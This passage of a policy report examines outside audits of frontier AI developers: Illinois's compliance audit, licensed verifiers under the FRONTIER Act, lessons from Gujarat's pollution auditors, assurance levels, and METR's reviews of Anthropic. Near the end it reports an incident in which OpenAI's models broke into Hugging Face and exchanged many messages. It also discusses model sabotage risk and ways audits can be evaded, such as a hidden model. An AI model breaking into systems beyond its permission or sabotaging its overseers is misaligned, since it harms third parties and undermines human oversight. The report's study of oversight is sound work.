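| Promised test | A laboratory simulation with 100 novices, run by outside evaluators | Whatever tests the company considers appropriate |
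| Promised condition for release | If the model raises novices' success rate by more than 5 percentage points, safeguards must block 99% of dangerous test requests | A vice president must consider the risk acceptable |
| What the company did | Found a 12-point rise, delayed the release by two months and built safeguards that blocked 99.4% | Asked the model 50 exam questions, of which it answered 45 correctly, and released it that week with the vice president's approval |
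| Audit finding | Substantially complied | Substantially complied |

Both findings are correct, since each company did what it had promised. But Birch's model will give the public the kind of help that Alder spent two months learning to block. A newspaper report that both companies had "passed their safety audits" would be accurate but very misleading.

The results can even make the company with stronger safeguards look worse. If Alder's safeguards had blocked only 98.7% of the requests and it had released the model anyway, the auditor might have reported a material deviation, and the Attorney General could have asked for a fine. Birch would still have had a clean report, despite having no comparable safeguards.

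A reader does learn from the audits that each framework accurately describes how the company behaves. A hospital choosing between the two models can therefore compare the frameworks and trust that the differences exist in practice. Without an audit, it could not tell whether Alder's strict promises were real or just marketing. Somebody still has to read the frameworks, because the audit report will not reveal that one is much stricter than the other.

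Audits may also encourage more companies to write frameworks like Birch's, because auditors make broken promises more likely to be discovered. The NYU Stern Center notes that some companies promise only that they "may also solicit external expert input", which nobody can meaningfully audit. Federal minimum requirements like those in the FRONTIER Act would limit this problem if the regulations were specific enough.

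### What a compliance audit can catch

Skipped or late tests are the simplest violations for an auditor to find. If a company's framework requires a hacking test before every release, and the company released five models last year, the auditor can ask for five sets of results and compare their dates with the release dates. If the fourth test took place nine days after the launch, the company broke its own rule. A reader of the transparency report might see only that the company had tested the model.

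An auditor can also discover that a safety officer has no real power. A framework might require the head of safety to approve each release. The company's records could show that this person learned of one launch only after marketing had announced it, and objected to another but was overruled by the chief executive, whom the framework gave no power to do so. No law requires the company to publish any of this. Illinois requires the auditor to examine whether the responsible senior staff have enough authority, so the audit report should cover these problems even if the company has not yet released a dangerous model.

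An auditor with access to a company's internal records can often identify false public statements easily. If the company announced that outside experts had spent two months testing a model, the auditor might learn from the contract and access logs that they had five days. The auditor could also compare old versions of the company's framework and find that it had weakened a commitment without publishing or justifying the change.

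A compliance audit would have been only partly useful in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing without promised safeguards. An auditor could have read the test results and the internal experts' reasons for concluding that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and so determined whether OpenAI had seriously assessed the model before releasing it. But the two sides also disagreed about what OpenAI's framework meant, and an auditor has no special authority to settle that. The auditor could at least have recommended clearer wording before the next release.

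### Supporters and opponents

TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told Illinois legislators that the state's audit requirement would force private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Other trade groups, including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress, argued that the requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors or established methods.

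As critics say, the act refers to "generally accepted auditing standards" that hardly exist yet for frontier AI. But checking whether a test took place before a launch takes little subjective judgment. TechNet's complaint applies mainly to vague promises, such as a commitment to take "appropriate" precautions, and a company can avoid that problem by making its commitments more precise. Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, said legislators had looked into the supply of auditors and found both small specialist firms and large accounting firms that could do the work. The NYU Stern Center adds that a legal requirement will encourage more firms to learn how to do it.

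The opposite objection is that the audit only certifies paperwork. Jeremy Kudon, the director of the American Innovators Network, complained that the big AI companies were essentially regulating themselves (Reed, 2026, *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’*). This is partly true, since the companies write the rules and choose the auditors. But Kudon also described the audit as the one part of the act he could not defend, and without it, the companies would regulate themselves with nobody checking. The audit also does not burden start-ups directly, because it applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

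A broken promise is a real failure, and people can check for one without first agreeing on how safe a model should be. If a company says it will not release a model until outsiders have tested it, then releases it without that testing, customers and governments have relied on something false. ARI argued that without outside verification, SB 53 would probably be enforced only in fairly egregious cases. Audits should also expose less egregious violations. They do nothing about promises that were too weak to begin with. The paperwork objection is therefore a good reason to demand more than a compliance audit, but that doesn't make it a good reason to oppose one.

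OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. Anthropic said the bill "takes the safety practices leading labs already follow voluntarily" and makes them a baseline, as Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026) reported. Anthropic's examples were safety frameworks, transparent reporting and whistleblower protection. California already required all three of large developers, and the main new requirement in the Illinois bill was the audit.

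OpenAI has become more enthusiastic about state rules. In August 2025, while SB 53 was pending, OpenAI (2025) urged California to avoid duplicating the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI was about to sign. By July 2026, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was listing "independent, objective audits" among the core elements of a national standard in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). He also warned against "policy creep" and wanted the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced models, arguing that states lack the expertise and access to classified systems.

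A compliance audit fits this position well. Illinois does not need anyone who can test a model, and OpenAI still sets the standard the auditor applies. That suits OpenAI, but it does not make the argument about expertise wrong. A state emergency management agency would read an audit report much more easily than it would judge whether a model's safeguards against biological weapons were good enough.

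## Licensed verifiers who judge whether safety measures are good enough

Birch, the imaginary developer that released a risky biology model because a vice president approved it, kept its very weak promises, so it would pass a compliance audit. An adequacy assessment should catch a company like Birch, because the assessor does not judge the company by its own framework.

Section 5 of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would require only the very large frontier developers in the bill's upper tier to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). An IVO is a private body licensed by the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

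### How an assessment would work

An IVO would assess a developer's safety framework, its governance, and how it monitors and reduces risks. According to the U.S. House of Representatives text, these risks include those from models that only the developer's own staff use. The IVO would work continuously and write a report at least every six months, or more often if it thought the risks justified it.

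The developer would have to give the IVO unredacted documents and access to its staff and systems. The developer could impose security rules, but only ones "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. Developers would have more control in a compliance audit, where they could restrict note-taking and copying. In its report, the IVO would have to describe any important limit on its access, so the government would learn of a refusal.

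Suppose Birch is a very large developer, and its IVO decides that 50 exam questions cannot show whether a model would help a novice grow a virus. On March 1 the IVO sends its report to Birch and the Under Secretary at the same time, so Birch cannot withhold bad findings. Nothing in section 5 stops Birch and the IVO from discussing a draft beforehand. The report recommends a proper laboratory simulation and stronger safeguards. Birch has until March 15 to tell the IVO what it has done or plans to do, and the IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether this is enough. By March 31 Birch must send that opinion and the main findings to the Under Secretary, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment. If the US Attorney General thinks Birch has redacted too much, the Under Secretary has 30 days to review the redactions.

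A model can change a lot in six months. If an IVO concludes that an earlier favorable finding no longer holds, perhaps because the model has a new ability, it must report this within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example to check whether someone else gets the same results.

However, it is unclear what would happen if Birch ignored the recommendations. Section 5 allows fines of up to $1 million a day for a developer that fails to hire an IVO, denies it access or does not send the required reports, but it does not expressly allow fines for leaving a dangerous weakness unfixed. Birch might be able to comply by stating in writing that it will not act on the recommendations.

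The Under Secretary might be able to close this gap by regulation. The bill calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", but the phrase appears in a list of rules about IVOs and may refer only to the IVOs' own mistakes. It might be safer to use the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. If every framework had to include a promise to carry out an IVO's recommendations, a developer that ignored them would violate its framework, which is punishable under the bill.

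The bill is stronger in an emergency. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend or restrict the model. For less urgent problems, the July text relies mostly on embarrassment. It also does not require an IVO to approve a model before release.

### Winning and losing a license

An organization that wants a license would submit a plan to the Under Secretary describing its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, how it would check that developers made corrections, and how it would keep up with new technology. To grant the license, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate to "ensure" that the models it assessed met the bill's standard. No applicant could meet this last requirement if it were read strictly,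 because an IVO can only recommend changes. The drafters presumably meant that an IVO's methods should be good enough to detect a failure.

Few organizations are expert in viruses, hacking and corporate governance all at once, so the bill lets an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment while remaining responsible for the whole. Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks would advise the Under Secretary on licenses.

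The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules. The duty to hire an IVO would start at least a year after the first IVO with room for a client was licensed, and would never start if nobody qualified. Demand for outside checks may arrive sooner, since Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31, 2026. That could give some future IVOs useful practice.

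The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if its plan was misleading, if the IVO seriously departed from the plan or neglected its duties, if it lost its independence, or if new technology made its methods obsolete. Most unusually, an IVO would also lose its license if models it had verified turned out not to meet the bill's standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and the failure happened because the developer did not make that correction.

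This gives IVOs a reason to be strict, but a weaker one than it first appears, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose a careless IVO approves five models, each with a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them does so in five years is:

0.99^(5 × 5) ≈ 78%

A careless IVO would probably have the same spotless record after five years as a careful one. But the bill allows the Under Secretary to revoke a license without waiting for a disaster. A near miss could be enough, as could a second IVO repeating the tests and getting a different result. The strength of the threat of revocation therefore depends on how often the Under Secretary orders such checks.

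The exception could also encourage IVOs to protect themselves by recommending long lists of corrections. An IVO that recommended 200 corrections would be more likely to have mentioned whatever eventually went wrong than one that recommended only the five most important. The developer would then have to guess which ones mattered. The Under Secretary could help by requiring IVOs to rank corrections by urgency.

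### Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk

An IVO would judge whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. It gives no formula, but the obvious method is to compare expected values:

expected loss = probability of catastrophe × size of the loss

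Take a model with $50 billion in expected benefits and one possible catastrophe, which would cost $1 trillion.

| Chance of the catastrophe | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 billion | Passes |
| 1% | $10 billion | Passes |
| 4% | $40 billion | Passes |
| 10% | $100 billion | Fails |

The model passes whenever the chance is below 5%, which is a very permissive standard. US agencies often value a life saved at about $13 million in cost-benefit analyses, and at that rate a trillion dollars is equivalent to about 77,000 deaths. Few people would accept a 4% chance of a disaster on that scale. If ten models each had an independent 4% chance of causing one, the chance of at least one disaster would be about one in three. The limit also rises with the benefits, so a model with $200 billion in benefits could pass with a risk of almost 20%.

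The result depends on the probability of a rare disaster, which nobody can yet measure well. Two analysts could start from the same laboratory simulation and reach opposite verdicts. One might expect two serious attempts at a biological attack each year, with a 10% chance that the model's help makes the difference and a 5% chance that a successful attack reaches catastrophic scale:

2 × 10% × 5% = 1%

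The other might double each of these three guesses:

4 × 20% × 10% = 8%

The first analyst would pass the model and the second would fail it, although neither has made an outlandish assumption.

The word "ensure" in the definition offers a way to deal with this. An IVO that cannot rule out the 8% estimate has arguably not ensured that the benefits outweigh the risk, so it should fail the model until the developer has better evidence or stronger safeguards. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, where it probably belongs. But the bill does not specify how to treat uncertainty, so the more lenient reading is also possible.

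The benefits are uncertain too, and they depend heavily on what the IVO compares the model with. If a rival already sells a model that is almost as good, the public might lose only $2 billion by waiting for a safer version. The highest acceptable chance of the trillion-dollar catastrophe would then be 0.2%, not 5%. The bill does not specify which comparison to make, and a developer would naturally choose the one that shows the larger benefit. Specialists in computer security and biology may also be poor judges of a company's economic forecasts.

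Another problem is that the definition compares total benefits with total risk. A $100 million safeguard might reduce the chance of the catastrophe from 3% to 1%, preventing $20 billion in expected losses, 200 times its cost. But the model already passes at 3%, so an IVO could not call the safeguard necessary to meet the standard. A better rule would also require any safeguard that prevents much more harm than it costs.

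The people who benefit may also differ from those at risk. Much of the $50 billion would go to the developer and its paying customers, while a pandemic would kill people who had never used the model. If the company is worth $50 billion, its owners cannot lose more than that, so a 4% chance of the catastrophe costs them at most $2 billion in expectation and everyone else at least $38 billion. Drug regulators also weigh benefits against risks, but a patient who takes a drug gets most of both and can refuse the drug.

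The standard still has to weigh benefits against risks, because no useful frontier model is completely free of catastrophic risk. Otherwise, a tiny chance of misuse could block a model that helps hospitals defend their networks. Congress could keep this comparison and add a maximum probability of catastrophe that applies regardless of the benefits. An IVO would still have to estimate the probability, but a developer could no longer justify a high one by predicting enormous profits.

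### Private governance

The idea of licensed private verifiers predates the FRONTIER Act. Dean Ball, who later wrote the paper on entity-based regulation with Ketan Ramakrishnan, proposed a voluntary version in April 2025 in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025). The government would authorize several private bodies to certify that developers met a heightened standard of care. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort claims (lawsuits over injuries or losses) when customers misused their models. If a customer used a certified company's model to commit fraud, for example, the victims could normally sue the customer but not the developer.

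Ball doubted that a single government regulator could adapt quickly enough to AI. He wanted the private bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance, to find out which worked best. He also noted that AI companies risk breaking antitrust law if they share safety information directly, and that a third party could pass it between them.

When he wrote the paper, Ball was a fellow at Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification of AI. California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, took a similar approach. The state's Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify developers, and certification would have helped a developer defend itself in some lawsuits. The bill did not pass that year.

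The FRONTIER Act keeps the competing private bodies, but the largest developers would have to take part, and under section 5 they would get no protection from lawsuits in return. This is better for potential victims, who could still sue a company that had passed an assessment. It also removes a reason for developers to look for a lenient verifier, whose certificate could have saved a developer billions of dollars in damages under Ball's plan.

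Supporters of the bill like its flexibility. Fathom praised it for setting one public standard without writing a particular test into law. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases that IVOs make the framework "adaptive in a way static rules never could". The threshold of 10^26 operations supports their argument, because it is already outdated and only a legislature can lower it. But a government agency could also update its testing methods without new legislation. The stronger argument for private bodies is that they can hire specialists faster than the government can and pay them more.

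### Verifiers who compete to be lenient

Each developer would choose and pay its own IVO, so competition might reward the IVO that demanded the least. IVOs would also have very few potential clients. If three IVOs shared six very large developers equally, losing one client would cost an IVO half its income. Section 5 lets a developer replace a strict IVO with a more lenient one without explaining the change.

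Fathom replies that the government would hold every IVO to the same standard and could revoke its license if its work proved inadequate. The Under Secretary would also approve each IVO's methods in advance and receive each report at the same time as the developer. IVOs would have to disclose their funding sources, and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on how independent they were.

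These protections are much stronger than anything in the Illinois audit law, but most of them require a capable Under Secretary. An official would need considerable expertise to notice that an IVO's virus test was too easy. A shortage of that expertise in government is one of the main reasons for using private verifiers, so the argument is partly circular. But the government could oversee IVOs with far fewer experts than it would need to assess every company itself. A small team could repeat a few of each IVO's tests every year, without telling the IVO in advance which ones.

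Employees could also help expose a lenient IVO, but the advocacy group ARI complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill does let members of the public report critical safety incidents confidentially, but an engineer who saw managers mislead an IVO would not necessarily have seen such an incident.

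### Private bodies deciding how much risk is acceptable

In September 2026, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders, asking Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). The same objection applies to an IVO, even though it is not an AI company, because nobody elected the people who would decide whether $50 billion in benefits justified a 4% chance of disaster.

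The bill's defenders can answer that Congress would set the standard, and the Under Secretary would approve the methods and write minimum requirements for assessments. On this view, an IVO would only apply public rules, as a private engineer does when inspecting a bridge.

The comparison with the engineer would be convincing if the rules were as specific as a building code. A bridge inspector does not have to weigh deaths against the bridge's convenience. Under the July bill, two honest IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about identical models because one valued the benefits more. The public might have trouble seeing that choice, since the developer could redact the assumptions behind it from the report as a trade secret.

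Congress could instead have the Under Secretary set, after public comment, the maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, the value to put on a life and the rules for counting benefits. The IVOs would then estimate what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, which are mainly technical questions. Developers and verifiers would have less discretion, but they would know what "acceptable" meant.

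### Protection from lawsuits

The bill would protect an IVO from almost any lawsuit over a catastrophe later caused by a model it had assessed while licensed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had met its legal obligations and followed the Under Secretary's rules could not be guilty of willful misconduct.

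An IVO would therefore not be liable for carelessness. Suppose an IVO forgot to run a promised hacking test, and the model then attacked a power grid and caused $5 billion in damage without injuring anyone. The owners of the grid could not sue the IVO. They could not sue even if it had skipped the test on purpose, because the exception does not cover property damage. Victims would also find it hard to get evidence, since they could not demand documents until the IVO had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but section 5 sets no fine for doing so, and the main penalty would be losing the license.

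The case for immunity is that hardly anyone would do the work without it. A firm with $30 million in annual revenue could not pay for a trillion-dollar disaster, and might not find an insurer willing to cover one. Fear of lawsuits could also make an IVO's reports less candid. And if the firm lost in court, it would go bankrupt long before most victims received anything.

This argument justifies a limit on liability better than it justifies near-total immunity. The bill could make a careless IVO liable for, say, ten times the fee it charged for the assessment. Victims of a catastrophe would still recover very little, but the IVO would have a strong financial reason to run every test it had promised. An insurer could cover a risk of that size, and would probably want to check the IVO's work first.

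### The November 2026 revision

The July bill had six sponsors, three from each party, and was still in committee as of September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Targeted News Service reported that Representative Lori Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19, with the full text to follow. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had led the July bill with her, had not formally joined the new one by early December, although Trahan said they were still talking.

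The revision adds guaranteed access for evaluators, the possibility that the government will assign them, and orders to correct problems. It also leaves stronger state laws in place.

Ordering developers to correct problems would fill the biggest gap in the July text, under which a developer could publish a damning assessment and change nothing. Having the government assign evaluators would most directly address the worry about leniency, because an IVO that did not depend on the developer for its next contract would have less reason to please it. The benefit would depend on how often the government used this power. If it did so only after a scandal, developers would choose their own evaluators until then.

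The change on state laws also affects audits, because Illinois could keep its compliance audit and another state could require an adequacy assessment with a stricter test than the federal one. Developers might then have to satisfy several verifiers with different standards, which supporters of a single national law most want to avoid.

Hashim and colleagues describe the revised bill as the least prescriptive of the three serious proposals in Congress, because it still has no binding federal safety standards. An order to correct a problem depends on the judgment that the problem exists. If the final text keeps the July definition of acceptable risk, a developer could challenge an order by offering a lower estimate of the probability of catastrophe or a higher estimate of its model's benefits, and a court would have no agreed way to choose between the estimates.

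## What makes an audit trustworthy

A trustworthy audit needs independence, access and competence. If the government assigned verifiers to AI companies, as the revised FRONTIER Act would allow, the public would have one less reason to distrust the verifiers' findings. But a company could still show an independent verifier too little, and a verifier with full access might lack the skill to interpret what it saw. Most of the evidence on independence comes from other industries.

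### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Many of these factories choose and pay the private firm that audits them. The rules looked strict on paper. The regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false readings could lose its certificate.

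Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the state's pollution regulator. They took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half for two years of new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the real cost of the measurements.
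- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors, and toward the end of the second year the engineers checked a sample of those readings too. The auditors reported that 93% of readings for soot and dust from boilers were within the legal limit, but the engineers found that only 41% were. Among the auditors' readings, 73% fell just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. These plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors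 probably did not take all the measurements.

Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. Firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly on the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come just from attracting more honest firms. Average pollution from these plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. But some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new rules put 39% of soot and dust readings just under the limit, while the engineers found 14% in that range.

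The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. Duflo and her colleagues argue that the changes support one another. For example, random checks do little if a plant can still rehire a lenient auditor, and an auditor who faces no checks can take a higher fee without reporting more accurately. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

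### What carries over to AI

Illinois bars an auditor's fee from depending on the result, but lets the company choose and pay the auditor. Gujarat had the same basic arrangement with more safeguards, and its auditors still misreported more than a quarter of the readings. The comparison is not exact, because a frontier AI company's auditor will have to sign a report that journalists and competitors will read, while Gujarat's regulator barely looked at the reports it received. But nothing in the experiment suggests that rules against obvious conflicts of interest are enough by themselves.

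Random checks would work well for compliance audits. Suppose an audit covers 50 tests that a developer promised to run, and the auditor has invented the results of ten. If a second team rechecks ten of the 50 at random, it has about a 92% chance of finding at least one invented result. If the auditor invented only one result, the chance is 20%. An overseer should therefore always recheck the most important tests and choose the rest at random.

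Paying AI auditors for accuracy would be harder. Gujarat's engineers used the same equipment as the auditors and could compare a reading with a fixed legal limit. Two teams testing an AI model might honestly disagree because one of them was better at drawing out the model's abilities. The better auditor could then lose a bonus that depended on matching the second team's result.

Plant owners in Gujarat also had good reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment. An honest report on an AI company will probably have less effect if no official is likely to act on it.

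Random assignment needs enough auditors and clients, and frontier AI has few of either. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often doubt an auditor's independence if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its revenue. To keep every client below 15%, an auditor would need at least seven clients of equal size. Brookings estimated that only five to eight companies fall under SB 53, so an auditor that did no other work would need nearly all of them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher for AI, or that auditors could also work for companies behind the frontier.

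A central fund would avoid much of this problem. A state could charge each large developer $1 million a year, which is at most 0.2% of its revenue, and use the money to pay auditors it assigns. Brundage and his colleagues did not commit to a particular funding model, but they wanted progress toward alternatives by the end of 2026, before company-paid auditing became established. In the meantime, they recommended publicly disclosing financial ties, requiring a waiting period for people who move between auditors and AI companies, and strictly separating auditing from consulting.

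### Overseeing the auditors

Financial auditing shows what an overseer can do when companies still pay their own auditors. After the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). This private nonprofit decides who may audit public companies, and it investigates and fines auditors. Congress also considered requiring companies to change auditors regularly, an idea three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported, but left it out of the law. When Duflo and colleagues published their study in 2013, they knew of no enacted reform in any industry that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

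Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, a nonprofit that would write auditing standards, subject to final government approval. It could also inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

The record of financial auditing since 2002 is a reason not to expect too much from AI audits. By the paper's own account, auditors have continued to struggle with conflicts of interest and have sometimes followed procedures so closely that they missed larger problems. The public also tends to believe a clean audit guarantees there was no fraud, which auditors do not promise. Similarly, an AI company's customers could easily mistake a clean audit for a guarantee of safety.

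The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly outside audit of how they meet their duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to society. The auditor must not have sold the platform related services in the previous 12 months and may not audit it for more than ten years in a row. The platform must give the auditor access to data and premises and answer the auditor's questions.

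In the EU, if the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will act on each recommendation or why it won't. Illinois could easily add this rule to its audit law, which does not require companies to respond to recommendations. The EU's rules on auditor independence are a weaker model, because the platform still chooses and pays the auditor.

### Four levels of assurance

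An independent auditor can still reach the wrong conclusion if it has to rely on what the company says. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. The costs and dates in the table are their rough estimates from January 2026, and the last two dates depend on large investments beginning soon.

| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Cost | Feasible |
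|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on or off, and some internal documents | Most of what the company says, including that it follows its written procedures | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
| 2: Moderate | Several months or more | Parts of the inner workings of key systems, samples of training and test records, past incidents, and staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
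| 3: High | Several years | All models, training data, major decisions as they happen, and internal messages about safety | That the monitoring tools work and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4: Very high | Continuous | Everything, with surprise inspections and records that reveal tampering | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

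Suppose a company has secretly trained a dangerous model. A level 1 auditor tests the model the company provides and has no way of knowing about the secret one. A level 2 auditor can also repeat some of the company's tests and check that customers are using the model it examined, but it would probably still miss the secret one.

A level 3 auditor could find the secret model by accounting for the company's computing power. For example, 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in a year. If the company can explain only 1.5 × 10^26 of these, the unexplained 10^26 would be enough to train a model that reaches the American compute threshold. A level 4 auditor would also consider whether the company had tampered with the chips or the records, and might need several independent teams and help from a government.

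The paper calls level 1 the peak of current practice and recommends it as a minimum for all frontier AI. It recommends level 2 for the leading companies in the near term. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet technically or organizationally feasible when the paper came out. Level 4 would mainly be for parties with strong reasons to distrust each other, such as the United States and China in an agreement on AI safety.

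Staff of organizations that assess AI companies, including METR and Apollo Research, helped write the paper. They would benefit if more companies had to buy audits, but they also know better than most people what is practical. The paper's scale is useful even to readers who reject its recommendations, because "independently audited" could mean three weeks of testing one model or years of access to everything. Some professions would not call a level 1 review an audit. A law that requires audits should at least make auditors state the level of assurance, which the Illinois act does not do.

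Deeper access also creates risks for the company. Someone could steal a model's weights from an auditor, or an auditor could carry one client's secrets to another. Other industries deal with this by making outsiders work on the company's premises or by splitting a secret among several people. Engineers are also developing secure computing environments for audits that prevent the auditor from copying the model and the company from seeing the tests. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

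Auditors should keep their tests secret from the company, which could otherwise train its model to answer them. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what it wasn't shown, as financial auditors sometimes do.

### Auditing the company as a whole

An auditor can be right about everything it examined and still be wrong about the danger. Brundage and his colleagues describe four ways this can happen:

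- The auditor examines the company's best-known model while staff use a riskier one internally.
- The company changes the software around a model after the audit, for example by loosening a filter or letting the model use new tools.
- Each component is safe alone, but an agent built from several of them can do harm.
- The public service is well protected, but the servers that store the model's weights are not.

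An auditor who looks only at the public version of one model could miss all four. The paper therefore recommends auditing the whole company, though not every audit has to cover everything. A specialist can examine only the security of the model weights, as long as the audit report explains which questions about the rest of the company remain unanswered.

Findings also go out of date. Suppose an auditor concludes on June 1 that a model cannot carry out a long cyberattack without human help. On June 20 the company releases software that lets the same model work for a week without stopping. The weights have not changed, but the finding may no longer be true. With yearly audits, the public would rely on that finding for another eleven months.

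To avoid leaving outdated findings in place, an auditor could list the conditions on which each finding depends and withdraw the finding when one of them changes. How often to check depends on what is being audited. A company's decision-making might need a full review once or twice a year, while a new model or a serious incident should prompt one immediately. Automated tools would have to monitor things that can change daily, such as filter settings. Deciding which changes matter is difficult because companies adjust their models constantly, and experts have not agreed on how large a gain in ability should trigger another review.

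### METR's reviews of Anthropic

According to Brundage and his colleagues, most outside evaluators of frontier models had the same access as ordinary users as of December 2025. A few had more, including the British and American government testing centers, which found problems that developers fixed before release. Some of the best-documented assessments since then come from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI companies are likely to lose control of their models. Its budget comes mostly from donations. It does not accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies.

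In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, meaning harmful actions the models took on their own. Anthropic shared both the redacted and unredacted drafts, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and METR agreed with the conclusion. Brundage and his colleagues, three of whom work at METR, count this among the first level 1 audits. However, METR judged Anthropic's argument and did not build its own, so the review could have missed a danger that neither of them thought of.

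A later review was more critical. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating scientific research. Many kinds of automated research could be dangerous, but Anthropic focused on AI research. The model did too well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work for those tests to show its limits, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who said whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months if Anthropic made modest improvements to the software around it.

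Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, an internal review and other unpublished evidence. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identified serious problems with the survey. The lowest answer an employee could choose was a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at zero. Five employees at first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic then contacted them to clarify what they meant. This could have put pressure on them, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received.

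Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and expected it to correct the report. METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, a possibility Anthropic did not address in its argument.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied largely on its own tests and on months of public use rather than on Anthropic's evidence. In those months, there had been no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. This record did not exist when Anthropic released the model, and collecting it would have put the public at risk if the model had been dangerous.

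The timing also limited the review. METR began on March 6, sent Anthropic its finished reviews on April 27 and published them in May. By then Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the review did not cover.

Anthropic had the right to remove sensitive information from METR's review and to veto its publication. It used neither power, and it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wants to end the veto in future. Even without one, this kind of review depends on someone asking for it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) says that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not.

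### The investigation at OpenAI

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the models had done. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit, but invited the team back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out that it was incomplete.

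According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the team received no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. The credit alone was worth about as much as a level 1 audit is estimated to cost. OpenAI gave the team about 1,300 transcripts of the models' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the models had exchanged.

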